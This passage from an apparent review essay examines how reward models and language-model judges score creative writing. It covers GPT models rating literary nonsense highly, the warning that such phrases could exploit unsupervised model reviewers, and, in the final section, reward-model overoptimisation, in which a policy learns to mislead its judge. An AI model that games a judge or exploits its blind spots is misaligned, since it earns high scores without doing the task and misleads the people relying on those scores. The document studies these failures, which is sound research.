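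Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RLMR*, kept a scalar reward model and corrected its scores. They give the example of an advertising slogan that must start with "X" and run to no more than 15 words. One response obeys and scores 8.9, another breaks the rules and scores 9.0, so training on the score alone favours the wrong one. In their method, a second language model draws up a checklist of the constraints in each request, and a draft passes only if it meets all of them. Every failing draft then loses a penalty δ, large enough to put it below the group's average:

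δ ≥ (n(v + γ) − S) / (n − k).

Here n is the number of drafts, k is the number that fail, v is the highest score among those that fail, S is the sum of all the original scores, and γ is how far below the new average the failing drafts must score. For example, if three drafts score 7, 8 and 4, only the 8 breaks a constraint, and γ is 1, then the penalty is (3 × 9 − 19) / 2 = 4. The failing draft drops from 8 to 4, which lowers the average to 5, so only the draft that scored 7 gets a positive advantage.

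A fixed penalty could not guarantee this, because the size needed depends on the other drafts. But the guarantee also means that if seven of eight drafts break a constraint, the eighth must end up above average, however dull it is. Liao and colleagues limit this problem by discarding groups in which every draft scores poorly.

The third design drops both pairwise comparison and the trained reward model. *POLARIS* (Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 3 Flash to score each draft separately against a rubric, and took off points for repetition and for missing the requested length. The writer was Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model. Because its drafts might come to score alike during training, leaving GRPO little to learn from, *POLARIS* added a human story to every group of five drafts. The stories came from 100 published anthologies, and a language model wrote a prompt that could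 have produced each story.

The mean μ and standard deviation σ come from the five drafts alone. If r* is the human story's reward, its advantage is

A* = α(r* − μ) / σ,

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The weight α rises from 0 to 0.4 over the first 15 steps. Suppose the drafts earn 0.40, 0.45, 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60, and the human story earns 0.70. At full weight the human story gets an advantage of 1.13, compared with 1.41 for the best draft. If the drafts later bunch together between 0.48 and 0.52 in equal steps, the human story's advantage rises to 5.66. The pull towards human prose therefore grows as the drafts become harder to tell apart. It does depend on the judge's taste, because a human story that scored below the drafts would get a negative advantage, and training would push the writer away from it.

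### Who judged the finished writers

All four projects asked people to compare finished texts, but they relied on those people to very different degrees.

| Project | Judge in training | Model judges in the evaluation | A key result with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | Pairwise judge | Separate reward model; a language model on WritingBench | 28 wins, 120 ties and 18 losses against scalar training |
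| Liao and colleagues | Scalar reward model with constraint check | Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus | 33.5% wins against a fixed mix of the two signals |
| Li and colleagues | Pairwise judge trained on screenwriters' choices | None for the finished stories | 66.8% wins and 20.9% losses against scalar training |
| Rajendhran and colleagues | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 51.2% against a larger Qwen model, counting ties as half |

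Li and colleagues report the most impressive results from human evaluation. On 300 new prompts, annotators preferred their writer to its starting model 72.4% of the time. They preferred it to Gemini 2.5 Pro 59.1% of the time and preferred Gemini 25.4% of the time. The training judge played no part in these evaluations. However, the comparison with Gemini used the task their writer was trained on, continuing a story from character profiles and an outline.

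They also tested a version of their method that replaced only the judge, using the scalar model that agreed with screenwriters 54.1% of the time. The full method beat this version with a win rate of 62.7%. The experiment shows that a judge that often agrees with screenwriters trains a better writer than one that agrees only slightly more often than chance. It doesn't show whether pairwise critiques train a better writer than a good scalar model would.

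RLMR's strongest evidence is on following constraints, because measuring that doesn't depend on taste. On IFEval, a test of instructions that a program can check, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 83.36% to 86.65%. Training on the writing score alone lowered the result to 80.41% and raised average length above 1,400 tokens. Writing quality on WritingBench, as judged by Claude 4 Sonnet, rose from 6.14 to 7.93, compared with 7.13 for a fixed mix of the two signals. Claude had no part in the training, which rules out simple overfitting to the judge, but gibberish also scored high on WritingBench in *Writing-Zero*.

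People compared RLMR's outputs with the alternatives on 200 requests. RLMR won outright 45.5% of the time against the writing score alone and 33.5% against the fixed mix. The abstract gives a win rate of 72.75%, which Liao and colleagues (2026) kept in the version published at the AAAI conference. That is the number you get by counting every comparison RLMR did not win as a tie (45.5 plus half of the remaining 54.5), which would be fair only if RLMR never lost.

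*POLARIS* is one of the few papers that let readers compare the training judge with an outside one. On the EQ-Bench Creative benchmark, the training judge, Gemini 3 Flash, compared texts in pairs and ranked the POLARIS writer third of 14 models, above both itself and the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.4 scored texts on the same benchmark one at a time, and its scores put the POLARIS writer seventh, below both Gemini models. The different formats may explain part of the drop, and less than a point separated fifth place from seventh.

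Rajendhran and colleagues argue that the high ranking cannot come from self-preference, because Gemini 3 Flash placed its own stories lower. They are right, but a judge can also favour a writer trained for 160 steps to score well with it. The GPT-5.4 scores are better evidence. On the rubric used in training, which runs from −159 to 108, GPT-5.4 gave the starting model 18.5 and the trained writer 52.1. The improvement therefore holds with a different judge, though this result does not test it on different criteria. Scores on a related rubric with different wording also rose, from 42.6 to 59.8.

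Most of the gain came from the judge's scores. GRPO without the human stories reached 49.7 on the training rubric. Injecting the stories added 2.4 points overall and 6.4 on requests for 8,000 to 12,000 words, but each method had only one training run, so some of that difference could be luck. Fine-tuning alone on the same stories did much worse, scoring −60.6 and producing texts that averaged more than twice the requested length.

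Two annotators then rated 60 texts without knowing which model had written them. The trained writer beat its starting model 67.5% of the time, with a 95% interval from 55% to 80%. It was level with the Qwen model three times its size, at 51.2%. GPT-5.4 had scored it more than nine points higher than that Qwen model on the training rubric, but with different prompts. The study is too small to rule out a modest lead for either the trained writer or the larger Qwen model, and it did not compare writers trained with and without the human stories.

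The annotators liked the trained writer's voice and atmosphere but found its language heavy with jargon and its details sometimes contradictory. One called some of the wordplay in a story about a synthesizer enthusiast "try hard". When Rajendhran and colleagues had earlier trained models towards the rubric's positive criteria, the prose turned purple, so they added a penalty for overwrought language. The writer that these annotators read had been trained with that penalty.

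## Expert editors and ordinary readers as sources of the signal

The annotators who read the POLARIS stories could name the wordplay that annoyed them, but a preference label records only which text someone preferred. An editor's corrections also show where the prose went wrong. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, used such corrections to train the Writing Quality Reward Model (WQRM).

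### Turning edits into scores

Their data came from LAMP, an earlier collection of 1,282 paragraphs of fiction and non-fiction. Language models wrote the paragraphs, and students on American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes in creative writing edited them, making about eight changes to each. Each draft and each edited version has a quality score from 1 to 10.

One edited paragraph gives four training examples: the original and edited versions paired in both orders, with the edited version marked as better, and each version alone with its score. Nobody has to compare the versions afterwards, because the edit implies a preference. The 1,000 paragraphs in the training set became 4,000 examples, far fewer than the 64,832 comparisons OpenAI released from its 2020 summarisation project.

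WQRM uses ModernBERT-Large, a fairly small network that processes text but does not generate it. The network turns each paragraph into a list of numbers, called a vector. An added layer converts the vector into a score between 1 and 10, and training reduces the squared difference between this score and the recorded one. For pairs, the model compares the two paragraphs' vectors, and training raises the probability it assigns to the editor's preference.

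Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu also fine-tuned a much larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, on the pairs. It scored 57.6% on their benchmark when it gave only its choice, and 67.3% when it also learned to imitate Claude 3.5 Sonnet's explanations. Most of the gain came from one set of 144 pairs of long stories, so it is weak evidence that explanations help in general. In *LitBench*, imitating another model's explanations had lowered accuracy.

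### What the benchmark rewards

The benchmark combines 4,729 pairs from five collections. GPT-4o and o3 are general-purpose OpenAI models from 2025 or earlier, and o3 generates reasoning before its answer. Pangram is a program that detects machine-written text.

| Collection | Pairs | What it compares | WQRM | o3 | GPT-4o | Pangram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Mirror | 1,120 | Human text with machine text | 99.8% | 67.7% | 7.5% | 100.0% |
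| Art or Artifice | 144 | Long stories, with at least one by a machine | 80.6% | 85.4% | 56.2% | 72.6% |
| LAMP test set | 1,206 | Machine drafts and edited versions | 72.6% | 41.4% | 37.8% | 56.5% |
| Style Mimic | 300 | Two human texts | 67.3% | 67.5% | 47.7% | 47.3% |
| LM Arena | 1,959 | Machine texts, judged by the public | 51.0% | 59.6% | 55.4% | 48.4% |
| Average of the five | | | 74.3% | 64.3% | 40.9% | 65.0% |

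GPT-4o did worse than chance at judging human prose against machine prose because it usually preferred the machine's. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu give an example in which a language model compared a restaurant scene by Annie Ernaux, who won the 2022 Nobel Prize in Literature, with its own version. The model chose its own version and praised the emotional depth.

WQRM's ten-point lead over o3 comes entirely from two collections, Synthetic Mirror and the LAMP test set. In Synthetic Mirror, a judge only has to recognise which text a person wrote, as Pangram's perfect score shows. The LAMP test set comes from the same editing project as WQRM's training data. On the other three collections, o3 did as well or better. Style Mimic is the best test of whether WQRM learned anything beyond how machine prose sounds, since people wrote both texts in each pair. WQRM scored 67.3% there, well above chance,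 but o3 matched it without any training on edits.

On LM Arena, where members of the public supplied the labels, WQRM performed at chance. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu suggest that these judgements are broader and noisier. But noise can't fully explain the result, because GPT-4o and o3 predicted the public's choices better than WQRM did. The *LitBench* model, trained on Reddit votes, was in turn close to chance on most tests involving edited drafts. The texts differed as well as the judges, but neither model seems to have learned a standard that editors and the public share.

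### Nine writers rank the revisions

In practice, WQRM is used to choose among revisions. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu fine-tuned GPT-4o and Llama on the LAMP edits to list weak phrases in a draft, write a replacement for each and substitute it. They then produced 100 first drafts of literary fiction, non-fiction and marketing copy, and 20 revisions of each. They scored the revisions with WQRM and discarded any that scored below the original draft.

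Nine writers from leading MFA programmes, three per text, ranked the draft, a randomly chosen revision from those that remained, and the revision with the highest WQRM score (best-of-20). The average rank, where 1 is best, was 2.26 for the draft, 2.09 for the random revision and 1.58 for the highest-scoring revision. Revising therefore helped a little, and choosing the revision by its score helped much more.

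The writers agreed with WQRM about which of two versions was better 66% of the time, and 72.2% when the scores differed by more than one point. An individual writer preferred the higher-scoring version only 55% of the time when the gap was half a point or less, and 80% of the time when it was above three points. WQRM's scores thus give some indication of how much better one version is, but reading them as Bradley–Terry scores overstates the difference, because a gap of three would then mean 95% agreement. A developer who used the scores directly in the training objective would push the policy harder than the writers' preferences justify.

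The trial shows that WQRM can pick a good revision from a small set, but it provides little evidence about what a policy would learn to write if trained with WQRM's score as its reward.

Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu then retrained WQRM and used it to compare language models with human writers. They added 100 paragraphs by prize-winning authors to the training data, each scored 10, and 80 that MFA students had published in literary magazines, each scored 7.5. When the writing prompt included a detailed outline, the retrained model gave the MFA students' writing a median score of 8.6 and the best language models' about 7. With only a short prompt, the language models' medians ranged from 4.8 to 6.6. The researchers conclude that language models are far behind trained writers. But they had given the added human paragraphs high scores because of who wrote them, so the reward model may have learned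 to favour signs of human authorship.

### The same passages before two groups of readers

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, hired 28 writers from leading US MFA programmes to imitate 50 celebrated authors. For each passage, the writers received 20 samples of the author's work, a description of the style and a detailed summary of a real scene. They had to recreate the scene in up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same prompt.

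The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each of 30 living authors. They bought each author's books, cut them into excerpts of 250 to 650 words, had GPT-4o summarise each excerpt, and trained the model to produce the excerpt from its summary. They left out of the training data any scenes the model would later have to recreate. The method relies only on the author's own prose, without a reward model or preference labels.

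The 28 writers and 516 college-educated readers in the US and UK compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which. Three writers and about 20 other readers judged each pair, and no writer judged their own work. The table gives the estimated probability that a reader chose the AI passage.

| AI writer | Quality: trained writers | Quality: other readers | Style: trained writers | Style: other readers |
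|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 19.3% | 62.1% | 32.0% | 52.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | 43.3% | 59.7% | 38.0% | 54.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, prompted | 19.3% | 50.3% | 16.7% | 45.5% |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 57.8% | 69.9% | 74.1% | 80.3% |

Before fine-tuning, the trained writers preferred the human passages to GPT-4o's, while most other readers preferred GPT-4o's. Training GPT-4o on the trained writers' choices would therefore push it away from prose that most other readers liked better. After fine-tuning, both groups favoured the AI passage, so the same text can please both. The trained writers also didn't reject all three models' prose equally. They chose Claude's passages nearly as often as the human ones, which an average over the models doesn't show.

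The paper's abstract reports odds ratios, which make the preferences look larger than they are. The analysis counts each choice twice, once for the chosen passage and once for the rejected one, so the reported ratio is the square of the ordinary odds. A 57.8% preference means odds of 1.37 to 1, but the abstract reports an odds ratio of 1.87.

The trained writers also agreed with one another much more than the general readers did. On the quality of the prompted passages, Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.41 among trained writers and 0.08 among general readers. If choices split evenly, two trained writers would agree about 70% of the time and two general readers about 54%. By the same reasoning as for OpenAI's labellers, a perfect model of the general readers would match their individual choices only 54% to 64% of the time. That range makes WQRM's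 poor result with the public seem less surprising, though LM Arena's users may agree with one another more or less than these readers did.

Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted passages as machine-written but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Trained writers were less likely to choose a prompted passage the more confidently Pangram flagged it, while the other readers showed no such aversion. Clichés explained about 16% of that link, so trained writers were mostly put off by other features, which fine-tuning removed without anyone having to define them.

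Several features of the experiment limit how far its result generalizes. Each fine-tuned model contributed one passage, so the comparison after fine-tuning is based on 30 AI texts, however many people read them. GPT-4o also corrected grammar, awkward phrasing and logical slips in those texts before readers saw them, so some of the preference may be for this polishing. Readers were instructed to consider coherence, fluency and effectiveness, and the first two criteria favour smooth prose over deliberately difficult prose.

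### Sameness, long words and labels

Ordinary readers and experts also disagreed about very short stories. Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas (2024), in *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models*, asked 60 people and 60 language models to write stories of at most five sentences around three words, such as stamp, letter and send. Their two experts were graduate psychology students with experience of creative writing. The other judges were 96 members of the public and three language models. These are the average creativity ratings out of 5:

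| Judges | Human stories | Machine stories |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.58 | 2.33 |
| Members of the public | 2.45 | 3.65 |
| Language models | 2.41 | 4.26 |

The public and the language models gave higher ratings to stories with a wider variety of words. Experts gave higher ratings to stories that differed more in meaning from others written for the same three words, while the public and the models rated such stories lower. Ismayilzada and colleagues conclude that elaborate language can make a story seem more creative than it is to untrained readers. However, machine stories used more words and resembled one another more closely, and the analysis did not separate these traits from authorship. These patterns may largely reflect whether each group preferred human or machine stories.

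The experts' training may also matter less here than how much they read. Each expert rated all 431 stories, while each member of the public rated about 14. The phrase "in the heart of the" occurs 33 times in the machine stories, whereas none of the five-word phrases listed for the human stories occurs more than twice. A reader may find the phrase atmospheric the first time but will be tired of it after 200 machine stories. This affects any reward model that learns from isolated pairs, because neither text in a pair shows how often the policy has used the same phrase elsewhere.

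The experts correctly guessed whether a person or a machine had written a story 94% of the time, and the public 81%. The experts had to guess for every story, so a dislike of machine writing could have lowered the creativity ratings they gave.

A 2026 study in the journal *Judgment and Decision Making* tested how readers' beliefs about who wrote a story affect their ratings of it. According to Arab48's *القرّاء يفضّلون قصص "تشات جي بي تي" رغم تحيّزهم للكتّاب* (2026), an Arabic press report, 1,682 adults each read one of six short stories, three by human writers and three by ChatGPT. The researchers told each reader, sometimes falsely, that a person or an AI had written the story. Readers found ChatGPT's stories more engaging and better written, but they also gave higher ratings to stories they believed a person had written, whether or not that was true.

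Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University, one of the researchers, suggested that people value authenticity and that ChatGPT's stories scored well because they were smooth and easy to read. Readers with a more favourable attitude to AI gave higher ratings to stories labelled as ChatGPT's. A developer who collects ratings without hiding authorship would therefore measure readers' attitudes to AI as well as the quality of the prose.

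In two further experiments, 905 people read a human story and a ChatGPT story on similar themes and tried to identify the source of each. They were right about 40% of the time in one experiment and 52% in the other. If guessing would have been right half the time, the 40% result suggests that readers noticed a difference but misinterpreted it, perhaps by assuming that the story they preferred was the human one. With so many readers, the ratings are precise for these six stories, but three by ChatGPT and three by humans are too few to represent either in general.

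### A better ear or a shared schooling

Supporters of expert labels can point to this difference in consistency. Trained writers often object to the same things, and in the imitation study two of three readers independently picked out the same awkward metaphor about uncooked spaghetti. Editors can also say how to fix a passage, which makes their objections usable for training. On this view, ordinary readers like a smooth paragraph at first sight but have not noticed that it explains what the scene already shows, or that its images are unoriginal. Expert labels would then train a reward model to detect faults that ordinary readers will notice after reading many similar stories.

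Agreement can also come from shared training. MFA students edited the LAMP paragraphs, writers recruited through MFA programmes ranked WQRM's revisions, and writers from similar programmes judged the imitations. WQRM's agreement with such judges is therefore agreement with people who had much the same education as those whose edits it learned from. Its scores favour few clichés, little ornament and unstated feeling, which is a respectable standard, but readers of romance or epic fantasy may want more ornament and more open feeling. The general readers in the imitation study often disagreed with one another, but as a group they clearly favoured GPT-4o's passages. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon treat them as closer to the book-buying public, and cite a New York Times quiz in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI passages.

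The dispute depends partly on whether ordinary readers would change their minds, as OpenAI's researchers often did when they discussed their disagreements over summaries. If readers of fiction moved towards the editors' choices after reading fifty more machine-written stories, or after somebody pointed out a fault, the editors' labels would reflect something real that readers miss at first. If readers still preferred the passage after hearing the objection, the labels would reflect a difference in taste. These studies measured first impressions, so their results fit either explanation.

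The evidence for trusting editors over ordinary readers is strongest on repetition, because a deployed model writes for millions of people and its habits become familiar. It is weaker on ornament and difficulty, where a reader who enjoys the easier passage is not mistaken about enjoying it. A developer can reasonably use expert labels for a literary writing tool, but should not describe the resulting score as a measure of writing quality for everyone.

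Some writers would reject both kinds of label. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) describes interviews with writers who learned that they had preferred AI text in a blind test. Many then said that the worth of writing lies in the process and intention behind it. According to Arab48, Luke Kennard, who teaches creative writing at the University of Birmingham, said the main issue is what purpose AI text serves and what it does to human creativity, rather than whether AI can produce coherent text. A reward model given only the text cannot learn to account for these concerns from a blind comparison.

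Cost also affects whose judgement a developer can use. The imitation study paid trained writers $75 for ten comparisons of quality. At that rate, collecting as many comparisons as OpenAI released for summaries would cost about $486,000. General readers earned about $15 an hour, but they agree so little that a developer would need many of them to judge each pair to learn what most prefer.

### What a short paid passage leaves out

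Most of these judgements concern a paragraph or a single scene. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon defend this choice by arguing that 450 words isolate the voice a writer must sustain in a longer work. They also thought the models of the time could not keep a plot coherent over thousands of words. But a short excerpt cannot show whether an ending follows from what came before, or whether the voice becomes tiresome over several chapters. The writers and the models worked from a detailed summary of somebody else's scene, so the study did not test who could invent a better scene.

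The human passages were imitations commissioned at $75 each. The writers had no time limit, but they had to follow another author's voice and outline. A reader who prefers the AI's version of a Han Kang scene is choosing it over a hired writer's imitation, not over Han Kang's own writing or what the hired writer would have written unprompted.

Payment also affects how people read. People who vote on Reddit stories chose to open them and could stop when bored, whereas a paid reader has to reach the end and give an answer. The researchers required written reasons for each choice and excluded people who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison. Two 450-word passages take more than three minutes to read at an ordinary speed, so someone could have skimmed them and still passed the time check.

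## Language models that rate literary nonsense highly

Christoph Heilig, a theologian at Ludwig Maximilian University (LMU) in Munich, researches how language models affect the interpretation of the New Testament, as described in LMU's interview *The discourse around AI has quasi-religious overtones*. He has also tested how the models score sentences that make almost no sense, and found that OpenAI's GPT models consistently gave them higher marks than plain prose. The news agency AFP covered these tests in March 2026, in a report The Star published as *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*. A developer who used one of these GPT models as an LLM judge would risk rewarding a writer for nonsense.

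### Three plain sentences, made stranger

Heilig began with three short, plain sentences about a man walking down a street in the rain and noticing a surveillance camera. He then altered them with words from several categories, including bodily references, film noir atmosphere and technical jargon, and asked the models to rate the literary quality of each version out of ten. He repeated the tests many times.

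The models gave a high rating even to one of the most extreme versions, which begins "Goetterdaemmerung's corpus haemorrhaged through cryptographic hash, eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum". The bleeding corpus presumably comes from the bodily words, the humming light from film noir and the hash (a short code computed from a piece of data) from the jargon. Götterdämmerung is the twilight of the gods and the eschaton is the end of the world. These words add grandeur but don't help the reader work out what is happening, and the man, the street and the rain no longer appear.

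Heilig tested OpenAI's models from GPT-5, released in August 2025, to GPT-5.4, the company's newest in March 2026. The preference persisted when he switched on their reasoning mode, in which a model works through a question before answering. The extra steps could help a model notice that a hash cannot bleed, but it can also use them to invent a meaning for the sentence.

The AFP report doesn't give the scores or the number of repetitions, and Heilig's study had not yet gone through peer review. The report therefore supports a claim about the direction of the preference but not its size. A rise from 4 to 8 would make a model useless as a judge of fiction. Even a rise from 6.5 to 7 could have a large effect on a model being trained to write, because GRPO divides by the spread of scores within a group.

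The starting text also makes the result harder to interpret. Those three sentences are not meant to be literary, and a careful reader might fairly give them a low mark for literary quality. Preferring a vivid description of rain to "It was raining" is ordinary taste. It would be damaging if a judge rated a meaningless version above an ornate version that made sense. Shuffling the words of the nonsense sentences would also help, because a judge that gave the shuffled version the same mark would be responding only to vocabulary.

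Asking a model to rate a text's literary quality may raise the score, because the request implies that the text is literature. *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (2025) found a related effect from labels saying who wrote a text, which swayed people's literary judgements and swayed those of language models more. A model may interpret a text more generously if it takes the writer to be an experimental poet.

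Heilig also added nonsense to arguments and asked the models to evaluate them. The additions could make the verdict either better or worse, so the problem isn't limited to ratings of style. Henry Shevlin of the University of Cambridge, who was not involved, told AFP that such phrases can "short circuit" a model's rational judgement, and that somebody could exploit this where models work with little human supervision. He gave the example of academic journals that use language models to review submissions. But he wasn't sure that people are very different, which depends on how they would rate the same sentences.

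Gibberish from Jia and colleagues' scalar-trained writer scored highly on WritingBench, which is independent evidence that a language model can give high marks to text that people can't read. Training had pushed that writer's score up, whereas Heilig assembled his sentences by hand from word lists.

### From a preference to a theory of training

Heilig had published a similar experiment in August 2025, soon after GPT-5 came out. He noticed that GPT-5's own fiction contained the same kind of empty imagery, which sounded literary but didn't make sense when he examined it. He hypothesised that OpenAI had optimised GPT-5 to write text that other language models would rate highly, rather than text that people would find coherent.

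The hypothesis is plausible because developers do train models on other models' judgments, as Liu and colleagues did. One available judge was GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model that tended to rate ornate phrases highly. In the Synthetic Mirror pairs, it usually chose the machine's text over the human one. *Evaluating the Creativity of LLMs in Persian Literary Text Generation* (2025) found that GPT-4o also tended to score machine-written literary texts above human ones in Persian.

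We can't tell from GPT-5's ratings where its preference for ornate phrases came from. The same network writes stories and rates other people's sentences, so training that made it more likely to write ornate phrases could also have made it rate them more highly. Human raters who liked such phrases could have caused both habits. Only OpenAI knows who or what chose between drafts of fiction during training.

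Heilig told AFP that a preference like this could pass from one version of a model to the next as companies use models to judge each other's work, and that he had found this in his testing. His tests indicate that the preference persisted from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. This could have happened because each version learned from its predecessor's judgments, but it could also have happened because all of them learned from the same human labels.

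After his August post, he noticed that GPT had begun to call some of his test phrases a "literary experiment", which suggested to him that someone at OpenAI had seen his work and modified the chatbot to recognise them. He may be right, but the phrases had been public since August, so a later model could also have learned them from its training text without anyone at OpenAI intending it. A model can learn to recognise known phrases and still rate new nonsense highly, so anyone repeating the test needs to write new phrases for each model.

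### Hurried raters and the "eyeball kick"

Another explanation blames people. The blogger Nostalgebraist analysed the fiction of DeepSeek's R1 model in the post *Hydrogen Jukeboxes*, which Scott Alexander discusses on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. Nostalgebraist borrowed the term "eyeball kick" from the poet Allen Ginsberg to describe a flashy stylistic move that grabs the reader's attention. In one example, a jar of a boy's laughter shattered and the sound "pooled on the floorboards like liquid amber".

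Nostalgebraist and another writer, Coagulopath, listed the most common of these moves, which appear in the writing of models from several developers. One is to pair something abstract with something concrete, such as grief with a kitchen table. Another is to reuse a small set of images, including shadows, echoes, whispers and heartbeats. Coagulopath complained that asking R1 for a different story was almost pointless because it rearranged the same material.

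Alexander thinks R1 and an experimental OpenAI model for fiction were both likely trained on the choices of people with little training in judging prose. Such a rater finds a phrase like "the whispering echo of a granite conundrum" impressive for half a second before realising that it means nothing, and will choose it if they move on before then. Such phrases are also easy to produce, since a model needs only twenty or thirty impressive words, a formula for attaching abstract nouns to concrete ones, and some idea of where to put the results. Alexander argues that a model with limited ability, under heavy pressure to impress, will learn these tricks before it learns to write well.

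Alexander supports this with a case that involves no machine judges. A Kenyan essayist, tired of hearing that his prose sounds like ChatGPT's, described preparing for the English composition paper in Kenya's primary school exam. Pupils had forty minutes to write, and they memorised lists of "wow words" because teachers rewarded a wide vocabulary. Their characters "strode purposefully" or "trudged wearily" instead of walking. Alexander adds that both pupils and markers had limited English, and he sees the same bottleneck in the training of language models. The comparison makes it credible that human graders alone could lead a model to write ornate prose, but it is an analogy, not evidence about how any company trained a model.

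There is better evidence that untrained readers have this preference. In the very short stories that Ismayilzada and colleagues collected, members of the public, unlike the experts, favoured varied vocabulary. A developer who bought ratings from such readers could easily end up with a reward model that overvalues elaborate language.

Those stories were coherent, however, and so are most of R1's eyeball kicks. Alexander says one of his examples basically achieves meaning and becomes grating only when something similar appears every three sentences. Heilig's sentences are much worse. Few raters, even hurried ones, seem likely to choose the haemorrhaging corpus over a decent description of a wet street.

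A reward model trained on human labels can learn to rate nonsense highly even if the human raters don't like it. Suppose raters slightly prefer a paragraph with one striking image to the same paragraph without it, and the reward model learns to add 0.3 points for each image. By the Bradley–Terry formula, one image gives a 57% preference. If the reward model keeps adding 0.3 for each image, a text with seven gains 2.1 points and should win 89% of the time, even if the images make no sense together and no rater ever saw a text like it.

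Alexander's emphasis on limited ability fits Heilig's results less well. Alexander describes R1 as a small model, but Heilig found the preference for literary nonsense in every generation up to GPT-5.4. If weak models rate superficially literary phrases highly because they can't do better, those ratings should gradually fall as models improve. The explanation based on hurried raters can still hold without limited ability, since more capable models are still trained to please the same raters.

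The two accounts can also both be true. People may have trained one model to rate ornate phrases highly, and that model may then have scored the next model's drafts.

### One rater against one grader

A blogger who drafts essays with Anthropic's Claude ran into the same problem while trying to remove the usual signs of machine prose. The blogger had a model write one paragraph five times from the same notes, then asked a model grader to pick the best. The grader's pick was worse than the blogger's original paragraph. In a blind comparison of human text with model rewrites, the blogger preferred the human text in 90% of cases, and the LLM judge preferred it in 5%.

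If the judge and the person rated the same pairs, they agreed on at most 15% of them. A gap this large is unlikely to be noise unless there were very few pairs, but it compares the judge with only one person. That person had spent weeks looking for machine mannerisms and may dislike them far more than most readers do.

The blogger suggests that the grader rated this style as good writing because it had been trained on it. This explanation would apply equally whether the model learned the style from hurried raters or from another model's ratings.

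The blogger explains why a developer cannot just reverse the choices of such a reliably wrong judge when selecting among several drafts. The lowest-scoring of five drafts mirrors the highest-scoring only if the scores are spread symmetrically, and they may not be. Suppose one draft in ten is garbled and the judge correctly ranks garbled drafts last. At least one of five drafts will be garbled 41% of the time, and the reversed judge will then choose a garbled one.

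The blogger instead combined a program that counts known mannerisms with several model critics, each checking for one kind of reasoning fault, and had a model revise the text until the counts fell. In a second blind test, on 40 new paragraphs, the blogger preferred the revised versions to a frontier model's single attempt, and chose them over the human originals about half the time. Forty comparisons are too few to rule out a true preference of up to 15 points either way. The blogger was again the only rater, and recognised some of the human paragraphs. The revised prose was a bit flat, but the blogger considered that better than the original mannerisms.

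### Evidence that could separate the explanations

OpenAI's training records would answer the question most directly. Without them, researchers could show people Heilig's series of sentences, first for a second or two each and then for as long as they like. If people rated the nonsense highly at first but lower on the second look, that would strongly support the explanation that hurried raters caused the models' high ratings. If they disliked it even at a glance, human labels could still be responsible, but only if a reward model had extrapolated a mild preference far beyond anything its raters had approved.

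Researchers could test that possibility by training two copies of the same open model, one on hurried people's choices between drafts and the other on an LLM judge's choices between the same drafts. Both copies would then rate new literary nonsense. If only the copy trained on the judge's choices rated it highly, Heilig's hypothesis would look much stronger. If both did, researchers could not tell from the preference which kind of training had produced it. The experiment would show what can cause the preference, but not what OpenAI did.

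Comparing models from different developers would also help, because the strength of the preference varies among them. *Evaluating the Creativity of LLMs in Persian Literary Text Generation* measured how closely two models' ratings matched the average of human raters' scores. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratings matched well on every criterion. GPT-4o's matched less closely, and in one instance they ran in the opposite direction. A preference for machine prose is therefore not an inevitable result of training on large amounts of text, although the comparison used real literary passages, not nonsense.

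Some developers of open models release versions from several stages of training, which would allow a further check. If a model already favoured Heilig's sentences before preference training, neither hurried raters nor machine judges could have caused this. The cause might be the books and web pages the model first learned from, where rare words and talk of the void appear more often in poetry than in instruction manuals.

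## Experiments in which the writer learns to mislead its judge

Heilig wrote his test sentences by hand, so his results don't show whether a model would find a judge's weaknesses on its own during training. Testing this requires scoring thousands of outputs at many points in a training run, and people are too slow and expensive for that. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced people with a large reward model and treated its scores as the truth. They could then measure how long training against a smaller imitation of that model kept improving the outputs.

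### A large reward model in place of people

Gao and colleagues used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as their reference judge, which they call "gold". It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. They used these labels to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with both the proxy and the reference judge. In what researchers call overoptimisation, the proxy score kept rising while the reference score rose at first and then fell.

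The fall followed a regular curve. If d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one, the reference score R is roughly

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d).

The starting policy scores 0. The constants α and β come from fitting the curves, and they differ between the two methods. Roughly, α sets how fast the score rises at first, and β sets how strongly further optimisation lowers it. This β is unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty, which uses the same letter.

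Best-of-n is easier to work through because its KL divergence depends only on n. It equals log n − (n − 1)/n, measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Here are the results for the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.25:

| Drafts per prompt (n) | KL divergence in nats | d | Reference score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
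| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
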